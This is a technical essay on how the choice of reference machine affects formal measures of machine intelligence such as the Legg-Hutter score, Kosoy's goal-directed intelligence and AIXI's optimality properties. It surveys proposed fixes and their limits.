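Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, proposes using the physical universe as the reference machine, so the starting point might not have to be a mathematical choice. Every bit takes up space, so he replaces the length of the shortest program with the volume of the smallest physical device that can emit a given message. The device might, for example, send photons to a sensor, with a different frequency for each letter. Instead of 2^-K, he gives each device a weight proportional to e^(-λV), where V is its volume and λ is a positive constant.

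Volume has an advantage over program length because it includes what the designer has built into the machine. On U_bad, a one-bit program prints the string s because s is already built in. A physical device that prints s has to store s somewhere, and the storage adds to its volume. Özkural uses this to answer the philosopher Panu Raatikainen, who had argued that nothing privileges one way of listing the computable functions over another, however bizarre. Özkural replies that any substantial reshuffling of the list takes up space in a physical device and so adds to its volume.

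Özkural also expects the constants of the theory to shrink or disappear. In the usual theory, describing two strings together takes a few extra bits of code to connect the two descriptions. He thinks that one device can pass photons directly to another with nothing extra to connect them, so the total volume is the sum of the two volumes. He asserts this without deriving it from a physical model.

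Özkural grants several difficulties. The definition is too abstract to use until someone connects it to physical law, which includes specifying exactly what counts as emitting a message. The smallest device would probably be large compared with its output. The universe, as a computer, has the lowest possible level of architecture, and science cannot yet fully describe how it works at that level. A description of a chess game in terms of elementary particles would be hopelessly long. For such large-scale problems, Özkural puts the relevant knowledge in a memory bank and measures the complexity of a message given what the memory contains.

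That last step brings back much of the original problem, because someone has to decide what goes into the memory. Özkural accepts this because he agrees with Solomonoff that no one can solve a problem of significant complexity without prior knowledge. Solomonoff had found a machine he considered objective, but rejected it because it contained no such knowledge. Although prior knowledge can help a learner, it can distort a measure of intelligence. If the memory bank contains the rules of chess, chess environments get much larger weights, which raises the scores of chess programs.

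The physical measure also requires choosing a quantity to measure and a value for the constant λ. Volume is one of seven quantities that Özkural suggests. The others are the energy a device uses and its action, which is energy multiplied by time, each counted for running the device, for building it, or for both. He gives no reason to expect them to rank messages in the same order. He calls 1 the unbiased value of λ but says that a smaller one may be preferable for physical reasons. Doubling λ has the same effect as doubling every program length, so it can reverse the ranking of two agents.

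Changing the units has the same effect as changing λ. Özkural favours Planck units, in which a cubic nanometre is about 2 × 10^77 units of volume. With λ = 1, each extra cubic nanometre would divide a device's weight by e^(2 × 10^77), so the smallest device would get practically all the weight.

Müller's relabelling problem also affects the definition of emission. Whoever builds the sensor decides which photons stand for which message, and a sufficiently elaborate sensor could turn a short flash into s. Even if we included the sensor in the volume to prevent this, we would still have to say where the measuring apparatus ends and the reader begins.

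### What a successful criterion would have to do

Any successful criterion for choosing a machine must favour some encodings over others, because the symmetry results rule out a stationary distribution that treats them all alike. We can't justify preferring an encoding by pointing to its short program on a favoured machine, because we would then have to justify that machine. Physics is the most promising source of an independent reason, but so far it offers only a list of candidate measures, with no argument for choosing one of them.

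The criterion must also exclude the dogmatic machine for "do nothing". That machine is compact, physically possible and close to ordinary machines in both directions, so the tests above don't reliably exclude it. Rejecting it just because it favours a useless policy would be circular.

A criterion could pick out a class of machines rather than a single one, as long as every machine in the class gives the same ranking of the agents we want to compare. Short translations between the machines do not guarantee this, as the example with environments A and B showed.

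## Definitions that weaken or avoid the choice

Ray Solomonoff long regarded the dependence on a reference machine as a serious flaw in his theory of prediction, but he came to see it as an advantage.

### Solomonoff's reasons for leaving the machine open

A prediction depends on the data and on prior knowledge. Solomonoff (2009), in *Algorithmic Probability*, argues that the choice of reference machine should express that prior knowledge. Somebody who knows the subject can choose a machine on which the likely explanations have short programs. If everyone had to use the same machine for every problem, that knowledge would go unused.

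Building the right functions into the machine can greatly lower the limit on prediction error. Solomonoff reports in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* that the expected total of the squared errors in his predictor's probabilities is at most about 0.35k, where k is the number of bits the machine needs to describe the source. If a source takes 1,000 bits on a plain machine and 100 bits on one with the right functions built in, the limit falls from about 350 to about 35.

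Solomonoff compares two physicians. One draws on his own experience with patients as well as his training, while the other goes strictly by the book to avoid bias. A lawyer would rather defend the second physician's decisions in court, but Solomonoff would rather be the first one's patient. He accepts that people who value objectivity can agree on a default machine, as long as they accept less accurate predictions.

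The machine can also change as the predictor learns. After a machine M solves one problem, Solomonoff replaces it with a machine M′ that treats the next problem as M would treat the two problems together. M′ therefore keeps everything M learned from the first problem. Computing M′ exactly takes a very long time, so in practice he would approximate it.

This is a good argument about predictors, but a score is meant for comparing agents, which requires a common standard. If every agent could use its own reference machine, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior for "do nothing" would get the highest possible score on its own measure. One way to get a common standard is to let each agent have its own prior and then subtract the complexity of that prior from the agent's score.

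### Goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, arrived at such a definition by asking whether behaviour alone can show that an agent is pursuing a goal. She separates the goal from the environment. A utility function u gives every possible history a value, and a prior ζ describes what the agent expects of the world.

If a policy counted as goal-directed whenever it was optimal for some prior and some utility function, every policy would count. A utility function can reward exactly what the policy does, or a prior can assign high probability to disaster after any other action, as the dogmatic prior does.

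Kosoy therefore charges for the complexity of the explanation. Her goal-directed intelligence g measures how much more complex a policy must be to do as well as π than the utility function and prior that explain π:

g(π) = max [ min K(π′) − K(u) − D(ζ) ]

The maximum is over all priors ζ and utility functions u. The minimum is over all policies π′ whose expected utility, given ζ and u, is at least that of π. D(ζ) is the penalty for the prior, in bits.

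Suppose a utility function of 200 bits and a prior that adds 300 bits explain an agent's behaviour, and no policy shorter than 5,000 bits does as well. Then g is at least 4,500. If a policy of 600 bits did as well, this explanation would give only 100, however long the agent's own program was. Padding a policy with irrelevant detail therefore does not raise g.

Encoding the policy in the goal doesn't raise the score either. Let π be a list of 1,000 actions chosen by coin tosses, and let u give full utility only to an agent that plays exactly this list. Then π is optimal, but describing u takes about 1,000 bits because the description has to contain the list. Describing a policy that plays the list also takes about 1,000 bits, so the difference is close to zero.

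The same holds for any policy. A short fixed program can turn a utility function of this kind into the policy it rewards by always choosing the action that continues to earn utility. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the utility function.

Some goals are far simpler than the policies that achieve them. For example, a fast program that plays chess well is much longer than the rules of chess, which fit on a page. Every policy has a utility function of this kind, but a policy can still be much more complex than its goal because g uses the best explanation available.

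The word "fast" matters because K ignores running time. A program that searches through every possible game is short and plays perfectly, although it would never finish in practice. More generally, if a prior ζ and a utility function u are computable, the instruction "find the best policy for ζ and u" gives a program only slightly longer than their descriptions. So no such explanation can make g large.

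Kosoy avoids this problem in two ways. One is to count computing time, as a second version of g does. The other is to use a prior such as Solomonoff's, which mixes computable hypotheses but is not itself computable, so no program can find the best policy exactly. If no computable policy does as well as π, g is infinite, and Kosoy calls π perfectly goal-directed.

### The charge for the prior

For D(ζ), Kosoy uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence of ζ from Solomonoff's prior, ζ0. For each hypothesis, this takes log2 of ζ0's weight divided by ζ's weight, then averages the results using ζ0's weights. If ζ rules out a hypothesis that ζ0 allows, the divergence can be infinite. Kosoy intends this to exclude dogmatic priors, and she holds that nobody can gain by encoding a policy in the prior.

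The divergence does not achieve this. Let u be the total reward, and let ζ put half its weight on an environment that gives full reward for playing exactly the earlier list of 1,000 coin-toss actions and nothing otherwise. ζ distributes the other half in the same proportions as ζ0, so every hypothesis in ζ0 keeps at least half its weight, and the divergence is at most 1 bit.

Under this prior, a policy that plays the list earns at least 1/2. Any policy that departs from the list earns less than 1/2, because it gets nothing from the first half of the prior and cannot get full reward from all of the second. Matching the list's reward therefore takes about 1,000 bits, so g is near 1,000 even though the list of actions is meaningless.

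A simple repair is to charge for the length of the shortest program that approximates ζ from below. Kosoy considered charging for the prior's description length before she settled on the divergence. A program for the prior above has to contain the list, so the charge rises to about 1,000 bits and the gain disappears. The repaired g is a difference of three complexities:

g(π) = max [ min K(π′) − K(u) − K(ζ) ]

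### Optimization power

Kosoy's measure is closely related to Eliezer Yudkowsky's older idea of optimization power. Optimization power measures how unlikely a random outcome would be to satisfy an agent's preferences at least as well as the actual outcome does. If the chance is 1 in 1,024, the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimization power, because 1,024 is 2^10.

To connect optimization power with g, Kosoy fixes ζ and u, treats the policy itself as the outcome, and gives each policy π′ a weight of 2^-K(π′). Optimization power is then −log2 of the total weight of the policies that do at least as well as π. If one policy contributes most of that total, optimization power is close to the minimum of K(π′) over those policies, which is the first term in g. With ζ and u fixed, the other two terms are constant, so they don't affect the ranking of agents.

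The match is looser when many policies do equally well. If exactly 1,024 policies do as well as π and each takes 30 bits, the simplest takes 30 bits, but their total weight is 2^-20, so the optimization power is 20 bits.

Optimization power needs someone to say what the agent wants. By searching over all utility functions and charging for each, g removes that requirement.

### How far g can move

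Kosoy states that switching universal machines changes g by at most a constant. For the repaired version, this follows from the invariance theorem in a few steps.

Take any prior ζ and utility function u. Whether one policy does as well as another depends on their expected utilities, not on the reference machine, so the same policies π′ qualify on U and on V. Each policy's complexity changes by at most c, so the lowest complexity among them also changes by at most c. K(u) and K(ζ) change by at most c each. The whole difference therefore changes by at most 3c for every choice of ζ and u, and so does its maximum:

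g_U(π) − 3c ≤ g_V(π) ≤ g_U(π) + 3c

Suppose c is 50, so that an agent's g can change by at most 150 bits between U and V. If two agents have 1,000 and 200 bits on U, the first has at least 850 on V and the second at most 350, so their order stays the same. But agents with 300 and 200 bits on U could have 150 and 350 on V, which would reverse their order. Since one agent can lose 3c while the other gains 3c, only a gap of more than 6c, here 300 bits, guarantees the order. If g is infinite on one machine, it is infinite on every machine.

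The Legg-Hutter score has no comparable margin. For c = 50, one agent's score would have to be more than 2^100 times another's to guarantee that their order stays the same when the complexity measure changes. Gaps that large almost never occur, because every agent gets full reward in some very simple environments and so scores well above zero.

The argument does not work for Kosoy's divergence because the prior ζ0 depends on the machine. If an environment's weight rises from 2^-10 on U to 1/2 on V, it counts 512 times as heavily in the average, so the divergence for the same ζ can change by much more than c.

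The definition also needs the search over priors. If it allowed only the universal prior of the reference machine, changing the machine would change which policies do as well as π. For example, suppose π is AIXI with the prior of an ordinary machine U, no computable policy does as well as π, and π's first action is not the blank one. Then g is infinite on U.

A machine like Hibbard's instead gives one environment a weight of 1/2 and all the others together less than 0.001. If the heavily weighted environment gives full reward for doing nothing and none otherwise, π earns less than 0.001 in total, while "do nothing" earns at least 1/2. The simplest policy that does as well as π now takes a few bits, so g falls from infinity to a few bits at most. The translation constant between the two machines can still be small, because the environment is so simple.

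Even in the repaired version, the guarantee applies only to machines fixed in advance, as it does for the Legg-Hutter score.

### Counting computation

The second version of g replaces K with a complexity C that includes computing time and memory. It represents a policy as a circuit that runs once per round, together with a program that builds the circuit. C is the sum of the program's length, the time and memory needed to build the circuit, and the time and memory the circuit uses when it runs. Building the circuit corresponds to training an agent, and running it to using the trained agent.

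The definition uses the logarithms of the two times. Searching through all strings of n bits takes about 2^n steps, so it adds roughly as much complexity as storing the right n bits in the program. A chess program that relies on exhaustive search therefore no longer counts as simple, and a strong, fast chess program can have a high g.

The 3c limit then holds only if each machine can simulate the other with bounded overhead. This condition is milder than it looks, because the choice of machine affects only the program that builds the circuit, not the size of the circuit.

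But C brings in a new choice, because each of its five terms needs a weight. Someone has to decide, for example, how many bits of program count as much as a doubling of the running time. Kosoy argues that raising the weights can lower an agent's g by at most a constant, and she thinks an agent that is perfectly goal-directed at low weights remains so at higher ones. Changing the weights can still change the ranking of agents with finite scores.

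### Whether a high g identifies the goal

A large g shows that some simple goal explains the agent's behaviour well, but another goal might explain it just as well. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows how serious this problem is when the agent may plan badly. It explains behaviour with a reward function and a planner, which turns reward functions into policies. Suppose we reverse the sign of the reward function and make the planner reverse the sign of its input before it plans. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and the new pair is about as simple as the old one. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether people like or hate what they pursue.

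The measure g has no planner to reverse. A utility function counts as a good explanation only if simpler policies achieve less utility, so a policy that scores high for u will usually score low for −u. But the 2017 paper argues that any reasonable account of human preferences is very complex. Since g subtracts K(u), it may give a higher score to a simpler goal that people don't have.

Kosoy conjectured that if an agent's g is high enough, all the goals and priors that give it such a high score imply nearly equivalent behaviour. She later thought her formal statement was false, although a different version might be true.

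### Environments as voters

In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Samuel Alexander compares agents without using scores or weights. He treats environments as voters in an election between two agents. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same.

Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to elections with finitely many voters and at least three candidates. Here the candidates are "A is more intelligent", "B is more intelligent" and "they are equally intelligent". A reasonable rule should respect unanimous preferences and rank any two candidates based only on how the voters rank those two. Arrow proved that the only such rules are dictatorships, in which one voter's preferences always decide the result.

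A single environment would be a poor basis for ranking agents, because in any fixed deterministic environment, an agent that replays a memorised list of actions can earn exactly as much reward as the most intelligent agent without looking at its observations.

With infinitely many voters there are other rules, and each corresponds to an ultrafilter. An ultrafilter is a collection of sets, which we can think of as winning blocs of environments. It has to meet four conditions:

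- The empty set is not a winning bloc.
- A winning bloc still wins if more environments join it.
- The environments that two winning blocs have in common also form a winning bloc.
- For any set of environments, either that set or the set of all the others is a winning bloc.

An ultrafilter is free if no environment is a winning bloc on its own, so no single environment decides every comparison. Agent A is more intelligent than agent B if the environments in which A earns more form a winning bloc. For any two agents, either one is more intelligent or they are equally intelligent. If A is more intelligent than B and B is more intelligent than C, then A is more intelligent than C.

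An agent that earns 10,000 more reward than another in some environment gains no more from it than if it had earned 0.00001 more. Alexander defends ignoring the margin by pointing out that every environment has one copy with all rewards 10,000 times larger and another with all rewards 100,000 times smaller.

The definition uses no reference machine, but each comparison depends on the ultrafilter and the list of environments, which together form what Alexander calls an electorate. Suppose A earns more in the even-numbered environments and B earns more in the odd-numbered ones. One of these two sets must be a winning bloc, but which one depends on the ultrafilter, since there are free ultrafilters of both kinds.

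Almost any two agents can be ranked in either order, depending on the choice of free ultrafilter. If two deterministic agents, A and B, react differently to some history, infinitely many environments reproduce that history and then reward A's reaction, and infinitely many others reward B's. Every infinite set of environments belongs to some free ultrafilter, so one ultrafilter ranks A higher and another ranks B higher. This gives a critic as much freedom as Leike and Hutter's mixing lemma does.

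Alexander accepts this dependence. He thinks a definition should expose arbitrary choices as parameters instead of hiding them. Choosing the electorate can also include other choices, such as how much early rewards count and how much risk an agent should take. He suggests that different electorates might measure different kinds of intelligence.

In return, he can prove theorems that hold for every electorate. For example, agents A and B can form a team that acts as A if the first observation is an even number and as B if it is odd. If A is more intelligent than A′, and B is more intelligent than B′, then the team of A and B is more intelligent than the team of A′ and B′.

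The proof also shows how coarse the comparison is. Either the environments with an even first observation or those with an odd one form a winning bloc. In the first case, the team is exactly as intelligent as A, regardless of B's ability.

Free ultrafilters are also difficult to use in practice, because mathematicians can prove that they exist but can't exhibit one. We can at least write down a reference machine and argue about it.

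### Weakness in place of simplicity

Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, rejects simplicity as a criterion for choosing policies. He argues that complexity is a property of how we write something down, whereas an agent's success depends on what it does. He defines intelligence as the ability to generalise from little data, and recommends the weakest policy that fits the data, meaning the one that rules out the least.

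In his formal model, a fact is the set of possible states of the world in which it is true. A vocabulary is the collection of facts that some system, such as a computer or a brain, can express directly. A statement is a set of facts from the vocabulary that can all be true together, and its complexity is the number of facts in it. A policy is a statement. Its completions are the statements that contain all of its facts, and its weakness is the number of its completions.

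Suppose fact a is true in states 1, 2 and 4, and fact b in states 1, 3 and 4. The statement that combines a and b has a complexity of 2 and is true in states 1 and 4. If the vocabulary also contains the fact "state 1 or state 4", a statement containing only that fact is true in the same states and has a complexity of 1. Bennett generalises this to a vocabulary that contains every possible fact, where a single fact can replace any statement, so all behaviours are equally simple.

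This clearly shows that complexity depends on the language. The same two facts show that weakness also depends on the vocabulary. Each row of the table counts the completions of two policies, one consisting of *a* alone and the other of *b* alone.

| Vocabulary | Completions of a | Completions of b | Weaker policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| a, b, "state 2" | 3 | 2 | a |
| a, b, "state 3" | 2 | 3 | b |

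Adding one fact breaks the tie in favor of *a* or *b*, depending on the fact. "State 2" can be true together with *a* but not with *b*, so adding it gives *a* one more completion. Adding "state 3" does the same for *b*.

Even with the full vocabulary, weakness depends on wording just as complexity does if we apply Bennett's definitions literally. Replacing the combination of a and b with the single fact "state 1 or state 4" doubles the number of completions, because a completion then has to include only one particular fact instead of two. We can avoid this by treating statements that are true in the same states as one statement.

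Bennett's case for weakness also assumes that all tasks in a vocabulary are equally likely, which makes a weaker policy more likely to be correct for a new task. He justifies this assumption by arguing that the environment does not favor any goal over another. But equal probabilities are still a prior, and they depend on which tasks the vocabulary can express. Hibbard's result for equally weighted environments showed how strongly such an assumption can affect the conclusion.

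In Bennett's experiments, weak policies generalised 110% to 500% better than simple ones. This supports weakness as a guide to learning in the vocabulary he tested, but it doesn't show which vocabulary to use when comparing agents.

Bennett also explains why simplicity often seems to work. He thinks engineers and natural selection both favour vocabularies in which widely useful, weak policies are short, so short policies tend to generalise well even though their shortness is not the cause. Similarly, people who travel by ambulance are more likely to die because serious injuries lead to both. If he is right, a "natural" machine is one that people or evolution have fitted to their tasks.

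### Rewards based on resources

The Legg-Hutter score takes the rewards in each environment as given. In *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, McCane (2026) asks whether these rewards have to be arbitrary and proposes a reward called intervention complexity, which comes from the environment itself and needs no outside judgement of what is good.

The proposal requires a resource function, ρ, which specifies what to count, such as program length, running time or energy. Each choice gives a different reward, so the result is a family of measures. McCane calls these measures canonical, but someone has to choose ρ, which encodes what he describes as an inductive bias.

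The choice of ρ also determines whether intervention complexity is computable. It is computable in polynomial time if ρ counts actions, but uncomputable without an oracle if ρ measures program length, which again depends on a reference machine. Counting actions avoids that dependence but requires deciding what counts as one action. For a robot, picking up a cup could be a single action or thousands of small motor commands.

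A standard reward also doesn't determine how much each environment should count, so an average over all environments still needs weights. McCane divides intelligence into competence, which is how close an agent comes to the best possible performance, and learning efficiency, which is how quickly its competence improves with experience. If one agent is more competent and another learns faster, ranking them overall requires deciding how to weigh competence against learning efficiency.

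## What agreement in the limit does for comparing agents

Both sides of the debate accept the invariance theorem. They disagree about what it guarantees when we compare two agents, because it allows one agent's score to fall by a factor of 2^c while the other's rises by the same factor.

### When a ranking must survive a change of machine

Suppose agent 1 scores higher than agent 2 on machine U. In the worst case, moving to machine V divides agent 1's score by 2^c and multiplies agent 2's by 2^c. Agent 1 is therefore certain to stay ahead if

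Υ_U(π1) / Υ_U(π2) > 2^2c

The theorem alone does not justify a weaker condition. Suppose environment A takes 2 bits to describe on U and environment B takes 6. Ignoring all other environments, an agent that earns full reward only in A scores 16 times as much as one that earns it only in B. On a machine where A and B both take 4 bits, the two agents tie, although each complexity has changed by only 2 bits.

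If c is 10, the ratio has to exceed 2^20, which is about a million. Scores are never that far apart on an ordinary machine. Every agent earns full reward in the environment Leike and Hutter call heaven. If heaven has a complexity of 15 bits, every agent scores at least 2^-15, or 1/32,768. No score exceeds 1, so no two agents' scores differ by more than a factor of 32,768, and the guarantee can apply only if c is 7 or less.

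This test is stricter than necessary, because heaven gives both agents the same reward and so cannot affect which of them leads. We can leave out whatever the agents have in common and compare only their advantages over each other. Let G be agent 1's total weighted advantage in the environments where it does better, and L be agent 2's in the environments where agent 2 does. Switching to V divides G by at most 2^c and multiplies L by at most 2^c, so agent 1 stays ahead if G/L exceeds 2^(2c).

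That ratio is hard to reach too. Suppose agent 1 starts with "up" and agent 2 with "down". An environment that gives full reward for starting with "down" and nothing otherwise adds its whole weight to L. If that environment has a complexity of 18 bits, L is at least 2^-18. Since G is at most 1, G/L is at most 262,144, again less than a million.

If L were zero, agent 2 would not do better than agent 1 in any environment, so agent 1 would stay ahead on every machine, however large the constant.

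### Every policy is Pareto optimal

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy, even one that does nothing, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Hutter had proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever universal prior it uses. That had looked like a merit that did not depend on the machine, but it does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy in this class.

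The proof uses the earlier environments that reproduce a history up to the point where two policies act differently, then send one to heaven and the other to hell. If some policy did at least as well as π everywhere and better somewhere, π would still score higher than it in one of these environments, a contradiction. These environments need only finitely many internal states, so the argument still holds if the score is restricted to a much smaller class of environments, as long as that class contains simple machines of this kind.

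The mixing lemma can therefore reverse the ranking of any two policies whose values differ in some environment. If π1 does better in one environment, π2 must do better in another, because π2 is also Pareto optimal. Suppose π1 leads by 0.1 in the first environment. Giving that environment a weight of 0.95 ranks π1 higher, because it contributes 0.095 to π1's lead and all the others together can reduce that lead by at most 0.05. Similarly, giving the second environment enough weight ranks π2 higher.

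Two policies compare the same way under every universal prior only if they earn the same reward in every environment, in which case they tie. A defender of Υ therefore cannot claim that a capable agent scores higher than an incapable one under every reference machine without first restricting which machines are allowed.

This does not contradict the guarantee above, because the critic chooses the second prior after seeing the agents. The reversal also requires a large change of prior. If π2's favourable environment has a complexity of 20 bits, raising its weight to 0.95 multiplies the weight by about a million, so the new prior is about 20 bits away from the old one. A defender who could justify limiting that distance to 5 bits would exclude this reversal.

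### Why complex environments do not settle the matter

Switching between two machines can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2^c, even if the environment is complex. The two machines assign proportionally close complexities to a complex environment, but its weight depends on the difference in bits, which can still be as large as c. The simplest environments have the largest single weights, and their two complexities need not be close even in proportion. With c = 10, one machine can assign 5 bits to an environment and the other 15.

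*Intelligence via ultrafilters* claims that performance in environments with a complexity of 100 or less "almost completely" determines the score. To check this, we need to know how many environments there are at each level of complexity as well as the weight of each one, because there are far more complex environments than simple ones.

The number of strings with prefix complexity at most k is 2^(k−K(k)), up to a constant factor. The lower bound comes from inputs that consist of the shortest program for k followed by k − K(k) more bits. A machine can run the program to get k and measure the program's length to get K(k), so it can compute how many bits are left to read. Each choice of those bits gives a different string, and the whole input is k bits long, apart from a fixed prefix.

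The upper limit comes from a theorem of Levin's. If a computer can approximate the terms of a series from below, and the series has a finite sum, then its kth term is at most a constant times 2^-K(k). The number of strings with complexity at most k, multiplied by 2^-k, is the kth term of such a series, whose sum is at most 2. Andreev (2017) uses the same theorem in *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity* to study how fast such sums converge.

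*New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* gives a related count for strings of a given length. A fixed fraction of all n-bit strings have the highest possible prefix complexity, n + K(n) up to a constant. Their total weight is about 2^n × 2^-(n+K(n)), which is again 2^-K(n).

The same count holds for environments, since each string can be built into its own environment, for example one that displays the string. The environments near level k therefore have a combined weight of about 2^-K(k). If K(100) is 10 bits, there are roughly 2^90 environments near level 100, each with a weight of 2^-100. Their combined weight is about the same as that of one environment with a complexity of 10 bits.

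These level weights fall slowly. Andreev notes that K(k) is at most (1 + ε) log k plus a constant for any ε > 0, so the weights are at least a constant times 1/k^(1+ε). The table shows how much this slow decline matters for two series that bound the weights from below.

| Weight of level k, in proportion to | Share beyond level 100 | Share beyond level 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/k^2 | 0.6% | 0.0006% |
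| 1/k^1.1 | 60% | 30% |

The real level weights exceed a constant multiple of each series, but the constants depend on the machine, so neither row gives the real share. The meaning of a complexity of 100 also depends on the machine. On the copy of U whose programs all begin with a million extra zeros, no environment has a complexity of 100 or less, so the whole score comes from above that level. On Hibbard's machine, a single environment with a complexity of one bit can supply nearly the whole score.

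A weaker form of the claim still holds. The weights have a finite sum, so on any machine some level leaves less than 1% of the total weight above it, and another leaves less than a millionth. But nobody can calculate such levels in general. Andreev's results imply that the level beyond which less than 2^-n remains grows faster than any computable function of n. *Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness* (2013) gives the equivalent result that the remainder of any computable series with a finite sum is at most a constant times the remainder of the series 2^-K(k).

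Part of the reason is that some enormous numbers, such as 10^100, have short descriptions. So together, the environments near level 10^100 outweigh those near most levels whose numbers have a few dozen random digits.

A finite list of environments is enough to show which of two agents scores higher if one agent's lead on the list exceeds the total weight of the environments outside it. If their scores on the list are close, we may need a longer list, and there is no general method for working out how long it must be.

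### More data for predictors

In the other limit, which defenders usually have in mind, the complexities stay fixed and the evidence grows. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) explains how strongly predictions converge in this case. Any two Solomonoff priors give every string probabilities within a constant factor of each other, so neither rules out anything the other allows. Once we scale the priors so that their probabilities add up to 1, a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins applies. It shows that as the two predictors see more of the same sequence, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event, however distant, tends to zero.

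This happens with probability 1 under either prior, but it can still fail on exceptional sequences. Those sequences would probably fail some test of randomness. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* examines the corresponding question for a universal prior and the true source, and finds that universality alone is not enough to prove or disprove convergence on every random sequence.

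Convergence also doesn't settle what a predictor should expect after a particular finite stretch of data. After ten zeros, most people expect another zero. A predictor based on an ordinary machine does too, because "print zeros forever" is shorter than "print ten zeros, then ones". On a machine with the second instruction built in, the second program is shorter, so the predictor expects a one. Neth grants for the sake of argument that long-run agreement still provides a desirable kind of objectivity, but he objects that no usable predictor has it.

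Solomonoff priors are uncomputable, so anyone who wants to use one needs a computable approximation. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable prior gives zero probability to some computable sequence. We can build such a sequence one bit at a time by always choosing the bit that is less likely under the prior, given the bits so far, or 0 if both are equally likely. Each bit then has a probability of at most 1/2 given the earlier ones, so the first n bits have a probability of at most 2^-n, which tends to zero.

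Two approximations can rule out different possibilities. For example, one prior might treat every sequence as tosses of a fair coin, while another gives half its probability to the fair coin and half to "zeros forever". The first gives "zeros forever" a probability of zero, however many zeros appear. After ten zeros, it still gives the next zero a probability of 0.5, while the second gives it 0.9995. Each further zero widens the gap between the probabilities they give to the zeros never ending. Neth cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that generalises this: if one prior allows something that another rules out, it also gives a positive probability to the two ending up in maximal disagreement.

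A defender of Solomonoff's theory therefore faces a dilemma. Keeping the convergence means keeping an uncomputable ideal, which cannot guide anyone's predictions. The defender could accept computable approximations instead, but then the choice of machine and approximation method may matter forever. One could admit only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but they would have to rule out some computable sequences in advance, which the theory was designed to avoid.

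Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold an uncomputable prior, since it can presumably represent and act on only a computable one. This doubt challenges a possible defence, that the approximations are only tools for reporting the Solomonoff probabilities one really holds. Also, although an algorithm exists that reaches the right value for a prediction in the limit, it need not get closer at every step.

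The dilemma rules out the guarantee, but it doesn't show that good approximations often disagree in practice. If two approximations both give positive probability to every sequence that a computer can produce within some time limit, they will come to agree on all of them. Their blind spots are then among the sequences that take longer to compute.

### More data for agents

None of this changes Υ, which applies its weights once. As agents gather data, the choice of machine could still matter less for the agents themselves, if AIXIs built on different machines all learned to act equally well. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) makes this precise in two ways. Both use the gap, in each round, between the expected future reward of the agent's policy and the best that any policy could achieve from the same position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap tends to zero in every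 environment in the class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all rounds so far tends to zero in every such environment.

Suppose one lever pays with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3. An agent pulls the worse lever in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better one in all other rounds. It makes ten bad pulls in the first 1,000 rounds. The agent is weakly optimal here because the share of bad pulls tends to zero, but it is not strongly optimal because the bad pulls never stop.

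Neither definition mentions a reference machine, so an agent that met one of them would be good by a standard that doesn't depend on the choice of machine. Orseau proved in 2010 that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is weakly optimal, which refuted Hutter's conjecture that AIXI was. AIXI's estimates converge only for the actions it takes. An AIXI on machine U may settle on the left lever and one on machine V on the right. Each can be correct about the lever it pulls and still never agree with the other agent about the lever it doesn't pull. Better data would correct this. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that a Bayesian agent learns enough to act optimally if it sees the history of another policy that explores enough.

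In some restricted cases, the prior's effect does disappear in the limit. One is the earlier exception for environments where the agent can always get back to any situation, provided the agent also looks further ahead as it gets older. Formally, these environments are ergodic Markov decision processes, where what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, define the effective horizon as the number of rounds after which only a given small share of the remaining discount weight is left. If each reward counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, all but 1% of the remaining weight lies in the next 459 rounds, whatever the agent's age. If the reward in round t counts 1/t^2, the horizon for the same 1% is about 99 times the agent's age. A detour of 1,000 rounds to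 test an unfamiliar action then takes up a large share of a young agent's remaining weight but almost none of an old agent's.

Leike and Hutter cite a theorem that a Bayesian agent is strongly optimal under these conditions if its prior covers only such processes. The restriction on the prior is essential because, if the agent also considers environments with a permanent hell, a dogmatic prior can keep it in a poor loop even when the real environment has no hell.

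One-step prediction is the other exception. In the earlier prediction task, a dogmatic prior made AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right. An agent that cares only about the next reward loses nothing by deviating when it expects the policy's next guess to be wrong. So it tries the other bit, and a single reward disproves the threat of hell. Leike and Hutter call this agent so "hedonistic" that no such threat can deter it. But it escapes the prior by not planning ahead, and most environments require planning.

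### BayesExp and the price of exploration

A more general remedy is to make the agent explore even when it expects exploring to reduce its reward. Lattimore's BayesExp, as described in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), behaves like AIXI most of the time, but it also estimates how much it could learn by exploring, measured by the expected change in its beliefs. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, then for one effective horizon it follows the policy it expects to be most informative. The threshold falls towards zero over time.

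This overcomes the dogmatic prior. In the earlier example with ε = 0.01, the agent was about 99% sure of the threat. If pulling the forbidden lever would show for certain whether the threat is real, the expected information from the pull is about 0.08 bits. AIXI pulls the lever only if it expects that information to bring more reward than the pull puts at risk. BayesExp pulls the lever once the threshold has fallen below 0.08 bits.

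The bursts of exploration become rarer because the agent runs out of things to learn. Cohen and colleagues explain this for priors with finite entropy, under which the expected information to gain is finite. The weights 2^-K have infinite entropy. Environments with complexity near k contribute about k × 2^-K(k) to it, and 2^-K(k) falls so slowly that these contributions add up to infinity. Weights that fall faster, such as 2^-2K, have finite entropy and still give every environment some weight.

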